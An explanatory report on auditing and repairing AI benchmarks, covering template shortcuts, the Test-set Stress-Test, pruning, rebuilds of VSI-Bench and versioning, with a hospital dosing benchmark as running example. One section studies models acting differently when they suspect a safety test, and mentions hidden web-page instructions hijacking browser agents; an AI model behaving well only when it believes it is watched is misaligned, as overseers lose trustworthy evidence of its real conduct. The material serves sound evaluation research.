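Testing a model without the pictures or video shows only what it can already do, even if it guesses freely. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model's knowledge. In one family of models, a larger language model raised the picture-free score on MMMU but made no difference to the video-free score on VSI-Bench. VSI-Bench therefore looks safe when tested with a model that has not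 been trained on its questions, but it contains patterns that a model could learn and use to raise its score.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

To measure what a model could learn, Brown and colleagues train one on the test itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test works like this:

1. Divide the questions at random into five equal groups, called *folds*.
2. Record how well a text-only model does on all the questions before any training.
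3. Train a copy of the model on the questions, options and answers from four folds.
4. Score that copy on the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
5. Repeat with a fresh copy until every fold has had its turn, then average the scores and subtract the untrained score.

No copy can succeed by memorising answers, because none is scored on a question it trained on. The subtraction removes what the model already knew, leaving an estimate of how much it learned from regularities in the test's text.

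The model was Qwen2-7B, a small open language model. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, Brown and colleagues use the ten tolerances from VSI-Bench. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one H200, a chip for AI computing, so the time and hardware it needs are no reason to skip it.

| Benchmark | Untrained score | Score after training on the other folds | Gain |
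|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding the scores.)

The two benchmarks with large gains are the ones built from templates. On VSI-Bench, the gain was larger for numerical questions (21.9 points) than for multiple-choice ones (13.6).

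The most instructive comparison is with MMStar, which had already been filtered to remove questions that language models could answer without the picture. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to what guessing among four options would give. The two benchmarks would therefore have looked equally sound in an ordinary partial-input test. After training, however, the gain on VSI-Bench was two and a half times the gain on MMStar.

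The result for MMMU depends somewhat on the measure. The gain is 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues count how often the model's top choice is right instead of using probabilities. That is still small compared with the gains on the template benchmarks.

A quicker version of the test replaces the language model with a *random forest*, a standard statistical method that combines many simple decision trees. It uses features that the builder chooses, such as the average size of each kind of object in the training folds. It runs in seconds on an ordinary computer and shows which features its predictions depend on. For VSI-Bench's object sizes, nearly all of the predictive power came from the average size of the category, so the builder knows what to change.

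### Using the test on the firm's benchmark

The drug-dose questions have no picture to hide, so the firm has to decide which part of the text a model should need to answer them. It can hide the question to test the options, or hide the patient's weight and dose but leave the drug's name to test the slots. If a small model trained on the options alone picks the right pump rate 95% of the time, the cause is probably something like the factor of 1,000.

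The firm should also choose its folds according to what it wants to measure. With random folds, each template will have about 40 of its 50 questions in the training set and ten in the test set, which is the right design for measuring what a developer could gain by training on the firm's templates. If the firm instead keeps all the questions from a template in the same fold, with eight templates in each, the model can succeed only by using patterns that carry over from one template to another, such as the right answer never being the largest option.

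Related questions can also inflate the result. VSI-Bench has many questions about each room, and random folds put some in the training set and others in the test set. Two questions about the order in which objects appear in a room may list several of the same objects, so the answer to one reveals part of the answer to the other. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room together, the random forest's score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly because of the questions on order. The language model's gain hardly changed, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Most of the problem in VSI-Bench therefore doesn't come from how they divided the questions, but a builder would have to try both divisions to find this out.

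### What the stress test can miss

A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, since a stronger model might learn more from the same text. The test also can't find patterns in the part of the input it hides. For example, if the correct object in a picture is usually near the centre, a model that sees only text can't use that pattern to raise its score.

The size of the gain also depends on details of the set-up. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and those answers received the credit expected from guessing. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but the extra points would come from learning the answer format. Repeated runs with different folds also gave gains between about 13 and 18 points, so a difference of three or four points is too small to rank two benchmarks reliably.

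The scores for individual questions are even less reliable. The language model and the random forest rated largely different questions as the most guessable. As with any automatic filter, a high score should only lead to a review of the question by an expert.

The trained model had access to most of the answer key, unlike a model tested in the usual way. The gain therefore measures how exploitable the benchmark is, but doesn't show that any particular model has exploited it.

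### Training on questions from the same templates

Models can learn these patterns without seeing the test's own answers. Brown and colleagues used the templates for seven of VSI-Bench's tasks to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms. They then trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model that accepts video input, on these questions and tested it on VSI-Bench.

| Test condition | Before training | After training | Gain |
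|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 36.7 | 57.1 | 20.4 |
| Without video | 25.9 | 44.7 | 18.8 |

The model improved almost as much without the video as with it. After training, it scored 44.7 without the video, more than the untrained model had scored with it. The improvement in the first row is therefore weak evidence that the model had become much better at understanding rooms.

The rise from 36.7 to 57.1 is weak evidence of better spatial understanding, because the model can get nearly all of that gain without the video. Better vision may still account for more than 1.6 points of it. The model may have learned to see some things that it could also have guessed, and the two scores can't separate these. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to present an answer.

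A search for leaked test questions would find nothing in this benchmark, because the rooms and questions were new. Drawing new slot values doesn't remove patterns that inflate scores if they come from the template, because every draw repeats them.

A benchmark that publishes its template code makes such training easy. The firm can't prevent it, but it can report the partial-input score beside the full score for every model and keep a few templates private. A model that does much better on the public templates than on private ones of similar difficulty has probably learned something about the public ones.

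A study in another field shows more clearly what happens when a learned pattern disappears. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) examines models that judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Builders can easily make "not enough information" examples by replacing the evidence with a fixed placeholder. It is harder to use a passage on the right topic that doesn't settle the claim.

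Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, on the placeholder examples. It got a perfect score on other placeholder examples in all five training runs. But it recognised none of the 54 examples that human annotators had confirmed as having relevant but insufficient evidence, and usually classified the evidence as supporting the claim. A copy trained on this harder kind of example recognised 69%.

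Training on the artefact can even remove an ability. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, handled the difficult cases well until Qiu and colleagues trained it on placeholders alone. It then failed in every run, in the same way as DeBERTa.

The firm faces the same temptation. Some of the real questions it collected leave out a fact, so it may want templates where the right response is to ask for more information. If the program makes them by deleting the whole sentence about the infusion bag, a model can learn to ask for more information when a question is short. On a ward, the volume is more likely to be a single fact missing from a full page of notes.

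### Flaws in multiple-choice questions

Some giveaways are visible within a single question, and language models can help find them. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to judge up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It checked for questions that appear online, options that reveal the answer, and violations of 19 rules that teachers use when writing exams. These include rules about clear wording, plausible wrong options, and making every option fit the question's grammar equally well.

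Balepur and colleagues have a better test than the usual one for options that give away the answer. They show a model only the options, ask it to guess the question as well as pick the answer, and count a right answer as a shortcut only if the guessed question is wrong. Researchers often assume that any right answer from the options alone is a shortcut, but the model may have worked out the question. For example, given a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, it might guess that the question is about recycling and choose the can. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, asking for the question reduced the share of questions with apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

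BenchMarker complements the stress test but can't replace it. The correction could hide some faults in a template benchmark. Four pump rates make it easy to guess that the question asks for a pump rate, so a judge might accept the guess and clear the question even though the model found the answer by dividing by 1,000. BenchMarker also checks each question separately, so it can't detect that half the answers are "2".

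Writing errors were by far the most common flaw. Every question sampled from HellaSwag, in which a model wrote the incorrect answers, broke at least two of the 19 writing rules. Questions from student exams broke far fewer. Across the benchmarks, ten models averaged 75% on questions with at least two writing errors and 83% on the rest. Harder questions may be harder to write well, so this doesn't prove that the errors caused the difference. But removing the badly written questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number of questions at random did. Removing questions with shortcuts left the ranking unchanged.

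The best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the shortcut decisions, and agreement on writing errors was only moderate. The percentages for individual benchmarks are therefore approximate, though the contrast between exam questions and the others is large.

Attempts to fix one flaw often introduced another. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with extra wrong options written by language models. The judges found implausible wrong options in 17% of its questions, compared with 7% in the original. The share of questions with a supposedly wrong option that was correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question, the marked answer is "zero" and a supposedly wrong option is "does not change", which means the same thing. MMLU-Pro lowered models' scores, as intended, but part of the drop must come from questions with more than one correct option.

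### Patterns in generated data

In tests of AI agents, the giveaway may be in the data files rather than the question. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, so an agent that relied on this order did not have to work out the direction of any causal link.

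Relying on the order of the columns inflated the agent's score from 0.018 to 0.639 on a scale from 0 to 1. The submitted code looked like ordinary statistical work because assuming an order is a normal technique in this field. A reviewer would have needed to know how the generator worked to see the problem.

Shao and colleagues constructed this case to test their audit method, so it shows how large such an effect can be but is little evidence of how often it occurs. In their audit of 2,385 agent runs on 15 benchmarks, agents found published answers much more often than they exploited patterns in the generator. But it is also easier to detect when an agent has found a published answer.

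The pump-rate template has a mild version of the same fault if it always gives the numbers in the order the formula uses them. The firm can generate a second set with the order shuffled and compare the scores. This check works for any suspected pattern that the builder can switch off, and it measures the pattern's effect on the models being tested.

### When a model recognises a safety test

A pattern in a safety test can affect the score without revealing any answer. Safety tests measure how a model tends to behave, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. For example, the firm might want to know whether a model would hide a dosing error from a doctor. If all 50 scenarios take place in the same invented hospital, with one tidy note about the error and one obvious chance to conceal it, they give the model several clues that it is being tested.

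Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

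Measurements like this can also have artefacts. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, including GPT and Gemini models. If the real conversations come from one model and the tests from another, some of the apparent test recognition is recognition of writing style.

Format can also inflate scores substantially. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models. Several were reasonably good at telling tests from real requests in ordinary transcripts, but fell to chance when some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. Gemma 2 9B, for example, dropped from 0.68 to 0.51. It had apparently been recognising the format of a benchmark, which is what a template repeats.

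Rewording the templates may help less with larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models of around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and the models more often recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and even the largest of these models is much smaller than a leading commercial one. Still, a strong model would probably suspect a contrived situation even if the wording were natural.

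A model that can recognise a test may not suspect one unprompted. *SayDo* (November 2026), which tests whether models control robots safely, searched the models' visible reasoning for suspicion that they were being tested. Such suspicion appeared in 19% of hazardous episodes that asked for a single response, and in 6% of those where the model controlled the robot step by step. Most cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

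The gap suggests that the test makes the model look safer than it is, but it may also arise because blatant hazards both arouse suspicion and are easier to avoid. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right behaviour in a test might be to refuse, but then carried out the instruction.

An experiment that changes only the cue gives stronger evidence. *WARP*, a 2026 study of AI agents that use web browsers, measured how often hidden instructions on a web page could hijack an agent. Adding an explicit sign that the task was a test lowered the success rate of these attacks by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark, while a neutral addition of the same length did not lower it. When asked, models also classified more than half of the runs on each of four published benchmarks as tests.

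Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. A builder therefore can't correct a safety score by assuming that models always behave worse when they believe the stakes are real, and has to measure the effect of such statements for each test.

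Some suspicion may be impossible to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that people don't yet use AI in many dangerous situations, so a well-informed model has good reason to doubt that they are real. If models are later given such tasks in real use, they may be equally suspicious, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to their behavior.

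A builder testing everyday behaviour can avoid most artificial cues by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, kept the opening part, and had a new model write the next reply. The new models classified these conversations as tests about as rarely as real traffic, and far less often than traditional safety tests. The method needs real conversations and will seldom produce a rare emergency, so it can't entirely replace invented scenarios.

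Where the firm needs invented scenarios, it can at least measure how artificial they look. Anthropic does this by pairing a test transcript with one from real use and counting how often the test seems more realistic. The firm could pair each scenario with a real request from the wards and ask a strong model to pick out the invented one. If the strong model succeeds nearly every time, the model under test can probably tell them apart too.

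## Repairing, releasing and maintaining the benchmark

The checks have left the hospital-software firm with a list of faults: an answer rule without its factor of 60, a drug listed at the wrong strength, a rewrite that dropped a condition, and a set of options that gives the answer away. Deleting the affected questions would be quickest, but it is seldom the best repair. For each fault, the firm can work through these steps:

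1. Trace the fault to its template, slot value, answer rule or rewrite, and find every question that shares it.
2. If experts agree on the right answer to the question as it stands, correct the rule or the source value and recompute the keys.
3. If they would agree after a change of wording, fix the template and regenerate its questions.
4. If each question is sound but the answers or options form a pattern, change how the program draws them.
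5. If a fact is missing, and real users also leave it out, make "cannot be answered" the key.
6. If none of these works, remove the question or the whole template.
7. Check a fresh sample and repeat the partial-input test. Withdraw the set if the error rate is still too high and the errors have no common cause.

| Repair | Cost in coverage | What happens to old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | None | The firm can mark saved answers again |
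| Fix the wording and regenerate | None | Every model has to run again on that template |
| Rebalance answers or options | The mix may differ from real use | Models have to run again |
| Accept "cannot be answered" | None; coverage often grows | Models have to run again, with new instructions |
| Remove questions | Some kinds of question shrink or disappear | The firm can recalculate scores on the questions that remain |
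| Withdraw the set | All of it | Old scores no longer support any claim |

The firm should keep every model's raw answers. Marking them again takes almost no work, while running an old model again may be impossible if its developer has retired it. When a repair requires new runs, the firm can test a few models on both versions of the benchmark to show readers how much the repair itself changed the scores.

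Rebalancing a template's answers can make the test score a poor guide to accuracy in use. In the template about whether a prescribed rate is right, the answer was "yes" 90% of the time. After the firm makes half of the rates wrong, always answering "yes" scores only 50%, but the test no longer has the ward's mix of prescriptions. A model that accepts 95% of the right rates and catches 40% of the wrong ones would score 67.5% on the balanced test, but on the ward it would be right 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5% of the time. Always answering "yes" would do slightly better there, at 90%, without catching any errors. The firm should publish a model's accuracy on right and wrong prescriptions separately, so that readers can calculate its overall accuracy for any mix.

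Accepting "cannot be answered" needs some care too. Ye and colleagues counted "N/A" as correct in MedCalc-Bench when the patient's notes lacked a necessary value. The firm has to state in the prompt that models may give this reply, and report how often a model gives it to questions it could have answered. The unanswerable questions must still make sense. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from SQuAD2.0, a reading test, that doesn't: "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A worker had made it by changing "is" to "isn't" in a question that had an answer.

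Removing questions reduces precision only slightly if they are removed evenly across templates. If the firm cut each of its 40 templates from 50 questions to 23, the margin of error at 70% accuracy would grow only from 8.0 to 8.2 points, because questions from the same template largely repeat one another. Removing ten whole templates instead would raise the margin to 9.2 points and leave ten kinds of question untested.

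### Pruning and its control

People who want to repair someone else's benchmark often can't regenerate it, so they delete questions. Brown and colleagues propose a method called Iterative Bias Pruning, which builds on their Test-set Stress-Test:

1. Score each question by how well a model that can't see the picture or video guesses it after training on other questions in the test.
2. Remove a batch of the most guessable questions.
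3. Train and score again on what is left.
4. Stop at a set number of removals, or when no remaining question is too guessable.

Developers have to repeat the scoring because deletions can create new patterns. If the first batch removes most of the counting questions whose answer is "2", then "3" may become the best guess.

A lower score without the video is weak evidence that pruning worked, because pruning deletes the questions a model can answer without the video. Brown and colleagues therefore also look at the gap between a model's scores with and without the video, and compare pruning with random removal of the same number of questions. Random removal leaves the gap unchanged on average, so its main use is to show how far the gap can move by chance.

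The released benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, is a smaller version of VSI-Bench made with hand-written filters, not the automated method. The filters used statistics about the answers, such as how close an object's size was to the average for its kind, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). The scores below are for LLaVA-Video-7B after training on 10,000 new questions from the same templates.

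| Questions | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| 54% removed at random (average of ten draws) | – | – | 12.4 |

The gap after random removal had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so chance doesn't explain the 4.3-point increase. The filters also changed the mix of question types, but that doesn't explain the increase either, because randomly removing as many questions of each type as the filters did again left the gap at 12.4 points. The automated method, run within each question type, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points when it removed as many questions as the filters did.

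The filters also deleted some useful questions. The totals imply that the trained model still scored about 8.7 points higher with the video than without it on the deleted questions, roughly half its advantage on the remaining ones. The filters removed 324 of the 378 medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 5 of the 217 easy ones, so the easy ones went from 4% of the benchmark to 9%. Brown and colleagues therefore treat VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate benchmark, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

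The debiased questions still contain some shortcuts. Training on the templates raised the model's score on them by 11.7 points without video and 17.4 points with video. Before that training, the model scored 10.8 points higher with video than without on the original benchmark and 11.0 points higher on the debiased version, so the filters mainly matter for models that have learned the patterns. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the debiased version.

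The control was especially useful on MMMU, the university-level test with pictures. Pruning 100 questions widened one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 trials that each removed 100 questions at random, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

The firm has its template code, so it should rarely need to prune. Pruning would delete most or all of the 50 pump-rate questions, but the firm could keep them by replacing the one option that gives the answer away.

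### Rebuilding VSI-Bench

Pruning questions with guessable answers also leaves wrong answer keys in place, and VSI-Bench had many. *ReVSI* (2026), a complete rebuild of the benchmark, traces many of these errors to the 3D scans on which the questions were based. Some scans lacked objects plainly visible in the video, and some gave doors and windows impossible heights. Room areas were often wrong where the scan was noisy or the space had no clear edge, as in a library.

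The keys are also based on the whole video, but many models receive only 16 to 64 still frames. Even if every key were right for the whole video, the keys would be right for a model given 16 frames on only 54% of the questions about relative distance and 28% of those about the order in which objects appear. With 64 frames, the figures rise to 92% and 70%. Template benchmarks in general carry this risk, because an answer rule may use information that the tested model never receives.

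The *ReVSI* team corrected the labels and measurements for 381 scenes by hand, regenerated the questions, and had people verify every one. They wrote separate keys for 16, 32, 64 and all frames, and dropped the task about order of appearance. They also changed what the templates ask:

| Task | Problem in VSI-Bench | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Always answering "2" scores 62% | Includes objects that appear once, and totals for two kinds of object |
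| Object size | The usual size is often a good guess | Leaves out beds, dishwashers and similar objects; keeps only 5% of refrigerators of ordinary height |
| Distance | Many objects are less than a metre apart and visible in one frame | Leaves these out and adds longer distances |
| Relative distance | Always asks for the nearest object | Also asks for the farthest |
| Direction | The viewer always faces the named object | The viewer sometimes faces away from it |

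The next table gives average scores on the seven tasks that both benchmarks contain. (Some of the VSI-Bench averages printed in *ReVSI* differ by several points, probably because they include the eighth task.)

| Model | VSI-Bench | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.2 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| VST-7B, trained on spatial questions | 59.9 | 46.4 |
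| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model VST-7B started from | 34.6 | 32.6 |

Qwen3-VL-32B was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on VSI-Bench but is well behind it on the rebuilt version. The commercial models were tested on only a sample of the questions, so small differences mean little, but a 12-point swing is hard to dismiss. Specialised training also helps less on the rebuilt version. VST-7B led its starting model by 25 points on VSI-Bench and now leads by 14. SpaceR-7B, another specialised model, led its starting model by more than 5 points and now trails it by 3.

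Results on the new opposite questions suggest why. Cambrian-S-7B, also trained on spatial questions, picked the nearest object correctly 67% of the time but the farthest only 7% of the time, when guessing would give about 24%. It was probably still answering the question about the nearest object. Writing an opposite version of a template takes minutes. The firm could write one that gives the pump rate and asks for the dose.

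*ReVSI* also includes a control that removes every frame showing the object in a counting question, so the right answer is always zero. People got all of these questions right and GPT-5.2 got 74%, but the six models with special spatial training got between 0% and 8%.

The rebuild has its own weaknesses. It changed the answer keys, questions, templates and frames together, so nobody can tell how much each change affected the scores. Most models scored higher on distance, partly because the new distances are longer and the allowed error is a percentage of the distance. Giving the same answer to every counting question still earns 52%, more than Qwen3-VL-32B's 47%. The work also took a lot of expert time, but when the source data are bad, only a rebuild can make the answer keys trustworthy.

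### Correcting a benchmark already in use

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to save as much of Humanity's Last Exam as possible. They kept 668 of its 2,500 handwritten questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and labelled the other 689 uncertain. Two teams of experts separately proposed repairs, and other experts chose between the proposals or combined them. Edits had to be as few as possible and could not change what a question tests.

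The published data record which part of each question changed and why. They also include the uncertain questions, with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it. Other benchmark builders should do the same, because an outsider can then challenge a single decision without repeating the whole review.

Zhai and colleagues would rather leave out a valid question than include a flawed one, arguing that an omission mostly reduces coverage while a flaw distorts comparisons. This holds only if the omissions are spread evenly across subjects. Their repairs concentrated on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and questions from fields where answers are harder to verify mostly went into the uncertain group. The certified questions therefore lean towards subjects with answers that are easier to check.

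After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose from 33% to 43%, and the other models gained roughly 8 to 11 points. On questions whose text or answer key had changed, GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%, so it now does better on the repaired questions than on the whole exam. One likely reason is that the exam's organisers kept only questions that leading models failed, and a wrong key makes an easy question look hard. However, language models proposed some of the repairs, so a few of the new keys may favour models' answers.

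Vendrow and colleagues wanted to find out whether models are fully reliable on easy questions. Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and many people blamed the remaining errors on the benchmark. The researchers sampled questions from 15 such benchmarks, gave them to several models, and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys, removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

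Of the 3,062 questions in the 14 text benchmarks, 310 were removed and only 26 had their answer keys corrected. Removal makes sense for a handwritten question with a missing equation, because repairing it would mean inventing a new problem. A template's author can usually supply the missing part, so someone building a benchmark from templates should expect to repair far more questions and remove far fewer.

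On the GSM8K sample, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures were real. Of three sets of logic puzzles written by programs, two had no faults and the third had nine in 200 questions. This is encouraging for templates, but the method can't find a wrong answer in the key if every model gives that same answer.

### Naming the version

Some researchers keep using the old version of a benchmark after a corrected one is released. Ye and colleagues had finished auditing version 1.0 of MedCalc-Bench when its builders began to release versions 1.1 and 1.2. The auditors stayed with 1.0 partly because most published results used it, including Anthropic's for its healthcare product. MedCalc-Bench also has a maintained successor, MedCalc-Bench Verified, and other researchers have made their own cleaned versions.

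Krohn-Grimberghe collected the published scores and warned that results on different versions are not directly comparable. GPT-4 scored 50.9% on the original test with one worked example, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model, scored no more than 34.8% on the Verified version without an example. A reader who saw both scores labelled only "MedCalc-Bench" might conclude that models had got worse.

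Even so, Krohn-Grimberghe reports that GLM-4.6V scored 81.5% on the Verified questions when the prompt included the formula, and describes this as better than all published results, including a 74% on the original test. That comparison is unsafe because the two tests have different answer keys. His comparison of the same model on the same questions, where including the formula raised the score from 51.9% to 81.5%, is much better evidence.

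A benchmark with "Verified" in its name can still contain errors. GPT-5.2 with tools failed 58 of the 198 Verified questions that GLM-4.6V had got wrong, and Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of these failures to faulty answer keys or scoring. Ten of those 19 came from one mismatched name in the script for APACHE-II, a score for intensive-care patients.

The firm should number every release and assign a new number whenever it changes a question, key, tolerance or prompt. It should keep old versions available, marked as withdrawn where necessary, so that others can reproduce earlier results. It should also list the questions changed in each version.

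### When every model passes

High scores alone are a poor reason to retire a template. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 questions from each of nine school-mathematics templates and looked for the rare failures of three small models. The failures clustered on particular slot values. In a template about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from questions with the fraction 2/7. On another template, with a majority vote over 16 attempts, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed more than twice as often as the other (0.061% compared with 0.025%).

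Measuring a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million questions if their values are drawn at random. Kim and colleagues draw the values that cause failures more often, then give each of those results less weight to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, this cut the number of model runs by a factor of 156.

Before retiring a template, the firm can search its slot values in the same way. If several models fail on the same value, the firm should check the answer key first. If only one model fails, the weakness is probably in that model, and a hospital would want to know about it.

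### A release record

General checklists for benchmarks already exist. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, in *BetterBench*, scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria and found that most neither reported the statistical significance of their results nor made them easy to replicate. The maintenance criteria cover only a check within the past year that the code still works, a way for users to report problems, and a named contact. *BetterBench* also recommends putting a unique identifier in the files so that developers can keep the questions out of training data. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, applied a medical checklist, also with 46 criteria, to 56 benchmarks and found that many neglected robustness and the risk that questions had leaked into training data.

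A template benchmark needs some further entries. The middle column shows what the firm might publish with version 1.1.

| Entry | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 40 templates with 40 different answer rules; 50 questions from each | Only the total number of questions |
| Coverage | 124 of 200 unseen real questions (62%), with a list of the other 76 | Only a list of topics |
| Answer keys | Two people wrote each rule separately; every source value has a date | A model wrote the keys and nobody recomputed them |
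| Review design | Five random questions per template; two pharmacists answered before seeing the key; they caught 12 of 20 planted errors | Reviewers saw the key first |
| Errors found | First round: 3 in 200, with three causes; 61 questions repaired. Second round: none in 200 new questions; upper bound about 2.5% | Only the last round |
| Partial-input scores | Options only: 26% before training on the other folds and 29% after; guessing gives 25% | No result after training |
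| Models used in construction | One model reworded the templates and another company's model checked them; neither is on the leaderboard | A tested model wrote questions or keys |
| Margin of error | 70% ± 8 points, clustered by template | ± 2 points, as if all 2,000 questions were independent |
| Version history | Changes since 1.0, question by question; three models' scores on both versions | Scores without a version number |

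The most important entry depends on what the reader wants to decide. A hospital choosing between two models that score three points apart should start with the margin of error for that difference. A developer who wants to train on the questions should first check the answer keys and the errors found. A hospital that wants a model to catch prescribing mistakes needs only the coverage entry, which lists them among the things the benchmark doesn't test.
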